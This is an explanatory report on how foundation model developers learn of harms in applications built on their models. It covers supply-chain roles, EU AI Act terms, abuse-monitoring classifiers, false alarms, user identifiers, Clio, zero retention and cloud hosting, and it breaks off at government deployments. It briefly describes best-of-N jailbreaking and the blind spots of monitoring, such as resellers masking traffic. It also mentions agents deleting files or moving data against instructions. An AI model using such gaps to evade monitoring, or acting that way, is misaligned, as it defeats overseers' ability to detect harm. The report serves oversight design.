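# How foundation model developers learn about harms in applications built on their models

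## Who is involved when a company builds on another company's model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on which other companies can build many applications. A law firm's research assistant and a language-learning app may run on the same model, which neither business trained. The company that can change the model is therefore separate from the people who see what the model does in practice. When an application harms someone, the company that trained the model may never learn of it, or may learn of it through its own monitoring or from the business that built the application, a user, a watchdog group, or a regulator.

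### The actors

The model developer is the company that trained the model, and it is "upstream" of everyone who builds on it. The host is the company whose computers run the model. The developer and the host are often the same company. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives OpenAI as an example of a company that fills every role, because it develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and offers the application. By contrast, the French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. Microsoft sells access to it through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model running elsewhere and receives the answer. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its host may be a cloud company or the business that uses the model,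 running it on its own hardware.

The deployer is the business that builds an application on someone else's model and offers it to users. Duolingo, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Duolingo Max product. There may be an intermediary between the deployer and the host, such as a company that resells access to several models through a single connection, or one that trains a model further for a particular trade and sells the result. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* dealt mainly with model developers when it first came out in 2023. The organisation, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, added model adapters, hosting services and application developers after public commenters asked for them.

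The end user uses the application, usually under a contract with the deployer and none with the model developer. A harmed third party is someone harmed by the application who never used it. Stein and colleagues mention job applicants whom a recruiter's AI screening tool may mark down because of their names. These applicants may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was.

### "Provider" and "deployer" in industry and in EU law

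The terms "provider" and "deployer" cause confusion because the EU's AI Act uses them differently from the industry. Partnership on AI calls the company that trains a foundation model a "model provider". *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "deployers" for the businesses that add their own modifications to the developer's model. Both usages are common in the industry.

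The Act starts from a distinction between a model and a system. A model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains in its answers to companies' questions. A provider is then whoever develops either of the two, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. So a hospital that buys a finished triage tool is a deployer in EU law. The firm that built the tool on another company's model is a provider, and since it integrated a model into its system the Act also calls it a "downstream provider". (Read literally, that term covers OpenAI too, as the maker of ChatGPT, because it applies even when a company integrates its own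 model.)

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes the result as a three-layer chain of model providers, system providers, and deployers or other operators. Industry usage tends to combine the second and third layers. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the definitions of provider, deployer and downstream provider, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

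A business can also occupy two layers, or move between them. A shop that builds a chatbot and runs it on its own website will usually be both provider and deployer of that system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer that puts its own brand on a high-risk system becomes its provider. Becoming the provider of the *model* is much harder. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models set an indicative threshold, which is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that threshold at present, so when a business fine-tunes a large model on its own data, the original developer almost always remains the model's provider.

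From here on, "deployer" has its industry meaning, which is the business that builds the application and offers it to users. "Model developer" means the company that trained the model. The EU terms appear only where a legal duty depends on them.

### One request through a pharmacy chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chain buys access to the model through a reseller, and a cloud company separate from the model developer hosts the model. A customer asks the chatbot whether her father can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and mentions that he is on warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

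The pharmacy's software sends her question to the model as part of a longer text. The text begins with the system prompt, the pharmacy's standing instructions to the model, which tell it to answer as the chain's assistant, rely on the product leaflets and keep every answer under fifty words. Retrieved documents come next. Here they are passages the software found in the pharmacy's database, including the leaflet's warning about blood thinners. The conversation so far comes last. The software sends all of this through the reseller to the host, where the model produces an answer. The answer gives the normal adult dose but, to stay under fifty words, leaves out the warning. A filter on the pharmacy's side checks for offensive language, finds none and lets the answer through. The daughter buys a packet, her father takes the tablets for a week, and he ends up in hospital with a stomach bleed.

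| Actor | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own model and its own test results | The request, unless the host or someone else passes it on |
| Host | The assembled text (system prompt, leaflet passages, conversation) and the model's answer | The rest of the database, the pharmacy's filter, anything that happens afterwards |
| Intermediary (the reseller) | The same text in transit, and the pharmacy's account | Anything that happens afterwards |
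| Deployer (the pharmacy) | Its instructions, database and filter, the conversation, perhaps the sale | The inside of the model; the father; the bleed, unless somebody complains |
| End user (the daughter) | Her question, the answer on the screen, the purchase, the bleed | The system prompt, the leaflet passages, the name of the model |
| Harmed third party (the father) | The tablets and the bleed | The chatbot, unless his daughter mentions it |

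The hospital is also involved. Its doctors see the bleed and, if they ask, learn that the patient took ibuprofen, but they have no particular reason to ask where the advice to take it came from.

Neumann and Singh write that each actor can usually see and control only the parts it manages. The host is a partial exception, since nearly all the text passes through its machines. But it receives that text as one block, with no record of how the pharmacy's software chose the passages or what the filter did with the answer. Abuse monitoring, the automated and human checking of traffic for breaches of the developer's rules, would probably not help much here, because neither the customer's ordinary question nor the polite answer looks like misuse.

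It is also unclear which part failed. The model left out a warning it had been given, which looks like a fault in the model, but it might have included the warning if the pharmacy had allowed it eighty words. Neumann and Singh give a comparable example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a crisis response. The result is a formal report on file about a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model responded sensibly to what the other components gave it.

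### What counts as a feedback channel

A feedback channel is any route by which information about harm in an application reaches the model developer. For a channel to work, three things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the harm and connects it with the application.
2. The information reaches the model developer.
3. The developer can act on it, for example by correcting the model, changing a safeguard or warning other deployers.

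In the pharmacy case, any of these steps can fail. The hospital may record a bleed without anyone linking it to the chatbot. The daughter may make the connection and complain to the pharmacy, which apologises and rewrites its system prompt but tells nobody upstream. Or she may find out which company made the model and write to it directly, but say only that its AI nearly killed her father. Without the name of the application, the date or the text of the answer, the developer would struggle to investigate.

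Several other flows of information resemble a feedback channel but serve a different purpose. Usage statistics show how many requests a customer sends and from which sector or country, but a steep rise in traffic from pharmacies would not show whether anyone had suffered bleeding. Product feedback, such as a thumbs-up button, measures whether people liked an answer. The daughter might well have pressed the button, since the reply was quick and clear and she had no way to know what was missing. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Tanjaya and Pratt for Partnership on AI, treats usage information, research on effects on society, reports of incidents and policy violations, and user feedback as four separate practices. The last two can overlap. A complaint typed into the comment box under a thumbs-down button takes the form of product feedback, but if it describes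 an injury and reaches the model developer, the comment box has served as a feedback channel.

Pre-release testing looks for harms before they occur. Partnership on AI recommends that developers evaluate a model themselves, let outside researchers examine it, and commission red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The testers choose the conditions for all of these tests, so they can miss harms that arise under other conditions. For example, a tester could ask about warfarin and ibuprofen a hundred times and get the warning every time, because no one thought to limit answers to fifty words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and the software around them.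 That dependence also makes accidental harm hard to foresee. Better testing can reduce the number of harms left to discover after release, but developers still need to hear about the ones that remain.

Information also flows the other way, from the model developer to the companies that build on its model. Under EU law, the developer must give these downstream providers documentation on the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical properties and training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Some open-source models are exempt. The documentation helps the pharmacy understand what it is buying, but it doesn't inform the developer about what happens once the pharmacy uses the model.

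### Three kinds of information after release

Once a model is in use, its developer could in principle learn three kinds of information, which Stein and colleagues distinguish by where in the supply chain each arises. They wrote for governments and want them to collect and connect such data, but the categories are just as useful to a model developer.

Integration and usage information covers which businesses build applications on a model, in which sectors and regions, and the volume of requests they send. Model hosts usually hold this information. In the pharmacy case, it would show that a pharmacy chain is a customer and how much text the chain sends.

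Application usage information describes how people use a particular application. Stein and colleagues list the purpose of a request (CV screening, therapy, medical advice), how much the application uses tools such as a web browser, and anonymised chat logs from users who have agreed to share them. The deployer usually holds this information. It would show that customers ask the chatbot about drug combinations, which the pharmacy may not have planned for.

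Impact and incident information covers what happens to people and society as a result, including near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. Some of it comes from companies, such as counts of declined requests and closed accounts, but most has to come from incident reports, surveys of affected people or public statistics. The father's bleed is an example, and none of the companies in the chain would normally learn of it.

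A feedback channel mainly carries this third kind of information, which is hard to interpret without the other two. The chat log shows that the answer left out a warning, the hospital record shows a bleed, and only someone who has both can see that one may have led to the other. Stein and colleagues give medicines regulation as an example of making this connection. The US Food and Drug Administration links individual doctors' observations to its monitoring of a drug's effects across the population, which helps it add warning labels or, in the extreme case, take a drug off the market. They note that doing the same for AI is harder because chat logs are private, data on who uses what can be commercially sensitive, and a company that must publish its misuse figures has a reason to detect less misuse.

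### Why pooling reports matters

A deployer knows its own application best and can fix its own system prompt, so it could reasonably ask why it should report harms to the model's developer at all.

Suppose a fault in a model harms someone in 1 out of every 200,000 sessions, and 100 deployers each run 50,000 sessions on that model. Across all 5 million sessions, about 25 people would be harmed, but each deployer would expect only 0.25 cases.

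If the cases fall independently of one another, the number at each deployer follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With an average of 0.25, the chance of no case is e^(−0.25), or about 78 per cent. The chance of exactly one is 0.25 × e^(−0.25), about 19 per cent. What remains is under 3 per cent:

| Cases at a deployer | Expected number of deployers, out of 100 |
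|---|---|
| None | 78 |
| One | 19 |
| Two or more | 3 |

So about 78 deployers see no sign that anything is wrong. Another 19 or so see a single bad event, which they could put down to a customer's misunderstanding, their own instructions or bad luck. Only about 3 see a second case that might make them suspicious. An organisation that received all 25 reports would see similar errors in about 22 applications with different system prompts and databases, and the obvious thing those applications share is the model.

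Real reporting channels lose most reports, which strengthens the case for pooling. If deployers learn of only one harm in five, each expects to know of 0.05 cases, and the chance that any of the hundred deployers knows of two is about 11 per cent. Pooling their reports would still yield about five cases.

The example unrealistically assumes that deployers are the same size and that the fault occurs equally often in every application. A deployer with 2 million sessions would expect 10 cases and could find the pattern without help, so pooling matters most for faults whose cases are scattered across many small businesses. Pooling also requires someone to recognise the reports as related, which is harder when the same tendency to drop warnings causes a bleed in one application and a ruined boiler in another. Finally, the reports need a session count, since 25 injuries in 5 million sessions indicates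 a fault ten times as frequent as 25 in 50 million, and that count usually has to come from the host.

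## What model developers can see in the traffic from their customers

A developer that runs its own model receives every request that its customers' applications send to the model. In the pharmacy case, the developer would take the host's place and hold both the assembled text and the answer. Large developers handle far more text than their staff could read, so software does almost all of the reading. The software mostly looks for people who break the usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with the model.

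### From the log to the closed account

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe their abuse monitoring in public documentation. The details differ, but all three store some traffic for a limited time, run classifiers on it, let a few people review what the classifiers flag, and act against accounts that repeatedly misuse their models.

By default, OpenAI logs customers' use of its API to monitor for abuse. The logs can include prompts, answers, and data derived from them, such as a classifier's verdict. OpenAI keeps no such logs for a few services, including audio transcription. Anthropic lists its data retention periods in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google lists those for its Gemini API in *Additional usage policies*. When businesses use Google's models through its cloud platform, Google logs prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity. Customers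 with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default.

| Service | What the company stores for monitoring | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, answers, classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context, answers | 55 days |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts, but only after a flag | Up to 90 days |

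All of these periods have exceptions. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI can keep logs longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Developers normally delete unflagged conversations on schedule, and an injury can take longer than that to come to light. If the daughter in the pharmacy case wrote to the model developer two months after her father's bleed, the conversation would probably no longer be in any of these logs.

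The companies store traffic because some misuse only shows up across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look like an isolated, clumsy attempt. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required that traffic to its most capable models be stored for 30 days, with temporary exceptions. The requirement applies even to customers who had arranged for zero data retention, under which the host stores nothing after answering.

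Classifiers do the first check while the user waits. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores how likely a piece of text is to break a given rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company runs real-time classifiers on all traffic to the models it covers, including traffic the company doesn't store. OpenAI describes checks that it introduced with GPT-5. It sorts requests by level of risk, and when it suspects a particular user, it may hold back the answer until further checks finish, instead of showing it word by word as usual. If the request fails those checks, the user gets no answer.

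Checks of this kind have to be fast. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes two additional, slower layers as common among providers. Heavier classifiers re-examine flagged exchanges when speed matters less, and other software periodically searches the accumulated logs for failures that the fast classifiers may not be able to detect.

OpenAI also uses delayed review for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misunderstood its instructions while doing something consequential, such as moving sensitive data or deleting files. The system can stop the conversation for some types of request but can only send an alert for others. It does not cover requests through the Chat Completions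 interface, though other checks still apply to them. Because the review runs separately from the agent's work, the agent may have deleted files before the system reacts.

The alert goes to the deployer, if the deployer has set up a way to receive it. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* specifies that the alert contains a broad category (unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity or "other") and the number of the request, so that the deployer can find the affected work in its own records. If the deployer investigates and finds that a customer lost a week's accounts, OpenAI will learn of the loss only if the deployer reports it.

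Human reviewers see very little of the traffic. At Google, authorised employees look at flagged content and confirm or correct the classifier's decision. Anthropic's employees cannot by default read stored conversations from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Some business customers object even to this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement, planned for release from autumn 2026, in which flags go straight to the customer for its own staff to review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system in which OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

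Model developers usually start with mild action against an account. Google may email the customer to ask about the use case, then limit access, suspend it, and in serious cases close the account. If a customer's GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. The emails may matter more for feedback than the sanctions do, because they give the customer a chance to explain what its application is for and who uses it, which may not be clear from the traffic alone.

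### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare compared with harmless ones, and this makes even a very good classifier unreliable in one particular sense. Suppose that a developer receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented, and real rates will differ by model and by type of misuse.)

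The classifier then flags 950 harmful requests. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,999,000, or about 100,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is

950 / (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The proportion of harmful requests in the traffic, called the base rate, is only 1 in 100,000 in this example. As a result, more than 99 in 100 of the classifier's flags are false, even though it correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless requests.

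A second, slower check can help a great deal. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 46 per cent of the remaining flags are correct:

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | n/a |
| After the classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

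At five minutes per flag, reviewing everything the first classifier flags would take about 1,050 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the flags that remain after the second check would take 19 or 20. The first classifier would need a false alarm rate about ninety times lower to reach the same precision on its own.

However, the system now misses 145 harmful requests a day, 50 at the first stage and 95 at the second. The assumed 1 per cent is also optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are those that already looked harmful, such as a toxicology student's question about lethal doses or a novelist's poisoning scene. These are harder to sort than ordinary traffic, and a second model given the same text may well make the same mistake as the first.

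Precision falls again when the developer looks for a rarer harm. With 100 harmful requests a day instead of 1,000, and the same two checks, only about 8 per cent of the final flags would be correct. A developer adding a classifier for an uncommon kind of bad advice would face this problem. Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts to get harder as systems grow.

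One solution is to act only on repeated flags. A harmless user who sends 20 requests a day would get 0.02 false flags a day on average. If false flags occurred independently, the chance of three in one day would be about 1 in 750,000, so three flags would be good grounds for suspicion. (They aren't fully independent, since the toxicology student will probably ask about poisons again tomorrow.) But an application that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day would produce about 100 false flags. Repeated flags are therefore much stronger evidence about one person than about a whole application, so it helps to know which requests come from the same person.

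### Marking end users without naming them

An API account normally belongs to the deployer, so all of the deployer's end users can look like a single customer to the model developer unless the deployer includes something in its requests to tell them apart.

OpenAI's solution is the safety identifier, a string that the deployer attaches to each request and that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making it by hashing the person's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string, and is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, the deployer can send a session number. The identifier replaced an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's help pages.

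Suppose that someone uses a tutoring app to ask, again and again, for help breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI sees the requests and the identifier. It doesn't see a name, but the tutoring company can hash the addresses in its own records and find the match. OpenAI can also send its warnings and blocking notices for an identifier to the deployer's support or investigation team. (Hashing protects the user less than it may appear to, since anyone who already holds a list of email addresses can hash them all and compare.)

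Sending user identifiers helps a deployer avoid losing access for its whole application because of one bad user. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which apply to models the company rates as high-risk in cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an entire organisation's access if the organisation sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. The GPT-5 checks work similarly for suspicious biology and chemistry requests, but blocks on individuals are harsher because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier.

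Identifiers are voluntary, however, and they don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so the deployer has to send the same identifier through each one. A blocked user can also open a new account with the deployer and receive a new identifier, so OpenAI asks deployers to prevent this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the general problem of people who create several identities, and proposes linking an agent's actions to a real person or company, with the identity visible only to authorised parties. A safety identifier is much weaker, because it shows only that the deployer believes certain requests came from the same user.

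An intermediary can make it even harder to tell end users apart. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, passes on a hashed identity when a model provider requires one. If a business hasn't supplied identifiers for its end users, OpenRouter sends all of that business's requests to the provider under a single identity for the account. In the pharmacy case, every customer of the chain could then look like the same person.

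These tools identify the person who misuses an application. In the pharmacy case, an identifier for the daughter would have given the developer no reason to look at her conversation.

### Harm that reads as ordinary advice

The published examples of what classifiers look for are fairly consistent. Google names hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. OpenAI's user-level blocks concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's new system for businesses looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. In most of these cases, the request or the answer contains evidence of the problem. A working recipe for a nerve agent, for example, is dangerous whoever asks for it. Context still matters, though, because a security tester and a thief may ask for the same code.

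Wrong advice is different because the words can be perfectly ordinary. "Take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, up to four times a day" is normal advice for a healthy adult. Given to the parent of a small child, it is an overdose. Whether the developer could detect the error depends on where the missing fact is:

- **The fact is in the request.** The parent wrote that the child is four, or, as in the pharmacy case, the leaflet passage contained the warning. A classifier with enough medical knowledge could compare the request with the answer and notice the mismatch.
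- **The fact is elsewhere in the application.** The child's age is in a patient record that the deployer's software didn't send. The deployer could find the error, but the developer could not.
- **The fact never entered the application.** The parent didn't mention the child's age and nobody asked. No amount of monitoring by either company would show that the answer was wrong for this patient.

Even when the request contains all the facts, the developer would have to build a classifier for that kind of error and accept its false alarms. A bad answer that the classifier caught might also have caused no injury, since the parent may have read the packet and ignored the chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, can be detected only through reports from the people affected.

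Agents are a partial exception. When an agent deletes a customer's files, the command may pass through the developer's machines, so the traffic contains the harmful act and not just advice that someone might follow. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can catch this sort of event. But the command alone doesn't show whether the customer wanted the files deleted, and OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions.

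### Finding patterns with Clio

All the classifiers described so far look for problems that somebody anticipated. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find ones nobody anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a way to study how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without employees reading their conversations.

Clio takes a sample of conversations and extracts attributes, called facets, from each. Ordinary software can count the turns, but for a facet like the topic, a language model reads the conversation and writes a short description, with instructions to leave out private information. Clio then converts these descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar descriptions, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts them into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and summary, again without private details,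 and arranges thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst can browse the result as a map, and might go from the heading "Writing" to a suspiciously large cluster of formulaic articles written for search engines.

To protect privacy, Clio also discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the finished summaries and removes any cluster in which it finds private information. Anthropic defines "private" broadly enough to include details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

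To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and checked the text at each stage for private details. These became rarer with each stage, and the researchers found none in the final clusters.

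The accuracy test is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic. It is weaker evidence that Clio would notice something subtle, such as missing warnings, because artificial conversations about known topics are tidier than real ones and the test didn't involve finding faults. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, since Clio produces free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, examines the extraction of private information from summaries of this kind.

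Anthropic has used Clio for enforcement as well as research. The company found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation would have revealed the network. Anthropic has also used Clio to find topics where its classifiers flag too much or too little. In the paper's example, running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

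It is less clear whether Clio helps Anthropic learn about other companies' applications. The published results from 2024 covered individual users of Anthropic's own website and left out all business customers, including everyone who used the API. Under its current retention page, Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics if that customer's contract permits it. A Clio-style study of API traffic would seem to fit that description, but the page doesn't mention Clio.

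If Anthropic applied Clio's privacy rules unchanged to API traffic, they would also hide faults in a single deployer's application. An account on the company's own website usually belongs to one person, but an API account belongs to a deployer, so Clio would discard a cluster of strange answers from one pharmacy chain because they all came from one account. A fault that appeared in twenty companies' applications, the kind for which pooling matters most, would be more likely to pass this filter. Even if Clio kept the pharmacy's conversations, sorting them by topic would probably produce a large, unremarkable cluster about common medicines. A facet for whether the answer left out a warning from the supplied documents might reveal the problem, but an analyst would have to suspect the omission before choosing that facet.

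### How often people notice before the monitors do

Records from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, provide some evidence of how much automated monitoring misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), by Chen, Yan and colleagues, examined these records and found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services.

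The researchers used the company's internal incident database for June 2020 to February 2024. They selected resolved or mitigated incidents that belonged to a generative AI service or had a term such as "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. This gave them hundreds of thousands of incidents, and they collected the same number from other services for comparison. They also read the records of a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations and classified the symptoms by hand. Poor performance, such as slow responses, accounted for 49.8 per cent of this smaller set, failed deployments for 35.7 per cent, and "invalid inference", in which the model's output was faulty, for 14.5 per cent.

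These were faults in a cloud service, not harms to users. Most involved speed or availability, and a dangerous answer that nobody reported would not be counted. The "people" also include Microsoft's own engineers, so 38.3 per cent is not the share that customers reported. All the data comes from one company and ends in early 2024, when 45.9 per cent of the AI services were still in development or preview and many monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The 38.3 per cent figure may well be lower today.

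Still, the details suggest that harmful answers would be harder to detect than the average incident in the study. Chen and colleagues note that invalid inference was often identified and reported by users. Human reports also took more work to handle, as many incidents had to pass between teams before reaching the right one. AI incidents took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 of the study's time units against 0.65 for other services. One automated monitor reproduced in the paper raises an alarm when more than 4 per cent of calls to a service fail within an hour. A call in which a chatbot recommends the wrong dose has succeeded, so a monitor of that type would count it as normal traffic.

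## Where the developer's view of an application ends

The monitoring described so far requires the developer to run its own model, know which account sent each request and keep the text for some weeks. Many deployers use foundation models under arrangements where at least one of these conditions is missing. A record of what happened often still exists, but the only party able to read it may be a cloud company, an army or the deployer.

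### Zero data retention and exemptions from human review

Under zero data retention, a developer that hosts its own model can still check requests as they arrive and act against an account, but it can't review the requests later. If the daughter in the pharmacy case wrote to the developer the day after her father's bleed, with the date and a screenshot, the developer would have no record to check them against. The pharmacy might have kept the conversation, but the developer would have to ask for it.

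The amount of evidence lost when a customer chooses zero retention depends on how quickly people complain. Suppose complaints arrive 60 days after the harmful answer on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which many complaints come early and a few come very late. A 30-day log would then hold 1 − e^(−30/60), or about 39 per cent, of the conversations that people complain about. A 55-day log would hold about 60 per cent, and a developer with zero retention would hold none. Switching from 30 days to zero therefore removes nearly all the evidence of harms that people report within a week, but makes less difference for harms that take months to surface, because most of those conversations would have been deleted before anyone complained.

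An exemption from human review is a smaller concession. The developer may still store the text and check it with software, but its employees don't read it. Somebody still has to decide which flags are correct. In the earlier worked example, fewer than half were correct even after two automated checks, so a developer without reviewers would either punish many innocent customers or act only on the clearest cases. The new systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced for businesses leave much of this work to the customer's own staff. That suits a bank looking for an employee who misuses its tools, but it is less useful when the customer's own product is at fault, since the customer may prefer to fix it quietly.

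Deployers have good reasons to want these terms. A law firm's prompts can contain a client's secrets, and the pharmacy's contain health data about people like the father, who never consented. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A supplier that processes data for a customer must generally follow the customer's instructions. Thieves can also steal stored conversations, and a court can order a company to hand them over. A hospital that insists on zero retention is therefore often protecting the same patients that monitoring is meant to protect.

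### Models hosted by a cloud company

Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, sells access to models from many developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Each developer delivers its model to AWS, which runs it in accounts that belong to the Bedrock team, one per developer in each region. AWS says the developers have no access to these accounts, so customers' requests do not reach them.

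AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes who does the monitoring. AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules and of the model developers' rules. If it finds a possible breach, it may email the account holder to ask about the use, and it can suspend access to one model or to the whole service. What AWS stores depends on the model:

- **Most OpenAI models.** AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days, for further automated checks. Eligible customers can ask for zero retention.
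- **Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.** AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's new safeguards programme have zero retention until the end of 2026. After that the 30-day rule applies to them too, although the programme plans to let them supply their own storage and encryption keys.

In both cases, AWS doesn't share the stored text with the model's developer. Each developer on Bedrock still writes its own acceptable use policy, but it can't observe customers' conduct and relies on AWS to enforce the policy.

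In an older version of its abuse detection page, AWS said that it might compile anonymised classifier metrics and share them with model developers. The newer version, which covers Claude Fable 5.1, doesn't mention this. Such metrics would be of limited use to developers. A rise in self-harm flags might prompt a developer to retest its model, but it wouldn't identify the application, and the metrics would miss any harm that the classifiers didn't recognise. The newer page does provide for one kind of report to an outside body, in which AWS may notify the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority when it detects apparent child sexual abuse material.

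Terms differ by cloud and by model. Microsoft has long told customers of its Azure OpenAI service that OpenAI does not receive their prompts or the model's answers. On Google Cloud, the logging rule described earlier covers most of Google's own models. A business that uses another developer's model there has to check the terms for that model.

One reason to keep the developer from seeing an application's data is security. A business that already stores its records with a cloud company has vetted that company, and it would have to vet any other company given access. AWS designs Bedrock so that even its own operators normally can't see customer data, apart from the exceptions for abuse detection. Model developers also sell applications, so a deployer may be reluctant to show a potential competitor what its customers ask for.

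Reports of harm are harder to pool when a model is offered through several hosts. In the example from the first section, a fault harmed 25 people across 100 deployers. If those deployers were split evenly between the developer's own API and three clouds, each host would serve the deployers behind about six of those harms. With only one harm in five coming to light, each host would learn of about one case. No host would see a pattern to investigate unless the four shared their reports.

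### Resellers and routing services

When a reseller uses the developer's own API, the developer still receives the text of every request, but under the reseller's account, which may combine the traffic of thousands of deployers.

Misuse by a small deployer is hard to see when its requests reach the developer through a reseller's account. Suppose an application sends 1,000 requests a day and classifiers correctly flag 20 of them. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, an application of that size with no misuse would produce about one flag a day, so 21 flags would stand out if the application had its own account. If it instead went through a reseller that sends 10 million requests a day, the developer would expect about 10,000 false flags from the reseller's account. Chance alone would move that daily total by about 100 in either direction (the square root of 10,000), so an extra 20 would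 not stand out unless the reseller passed on an identifier for each application.

Even when the developer notices a problem, it may not know whom to contact. It can ask the reseller to investigate. It can also suspend the reseller, but that would cut off every deployer the reseller serves, which is out of proportion to one bad application. An end user may not know which developer to contact either, because a routing service may send requests to different models according to price or availability. The daughter's question on Monday and her follow-up on Tuesday could go to two different developers. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make these chains even more changeable, because an agent can choose a service by itself in the middle of a task. The deployer would then need its own logs to find out which model had answered.

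Through a reseller, small deployers get access to dozens of models with one contract and one bill, and they can switch to another service within minutes if one fails. The reseller does not want to give its customer list to a developer that could approach those customers directly.

### Government and classified systems

Court documents from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) describe a classified deployment in unusual detail. The department has used Claude Gov, a dedicated version of Claude, since March 2025 and obtains it through other companies' platforms.

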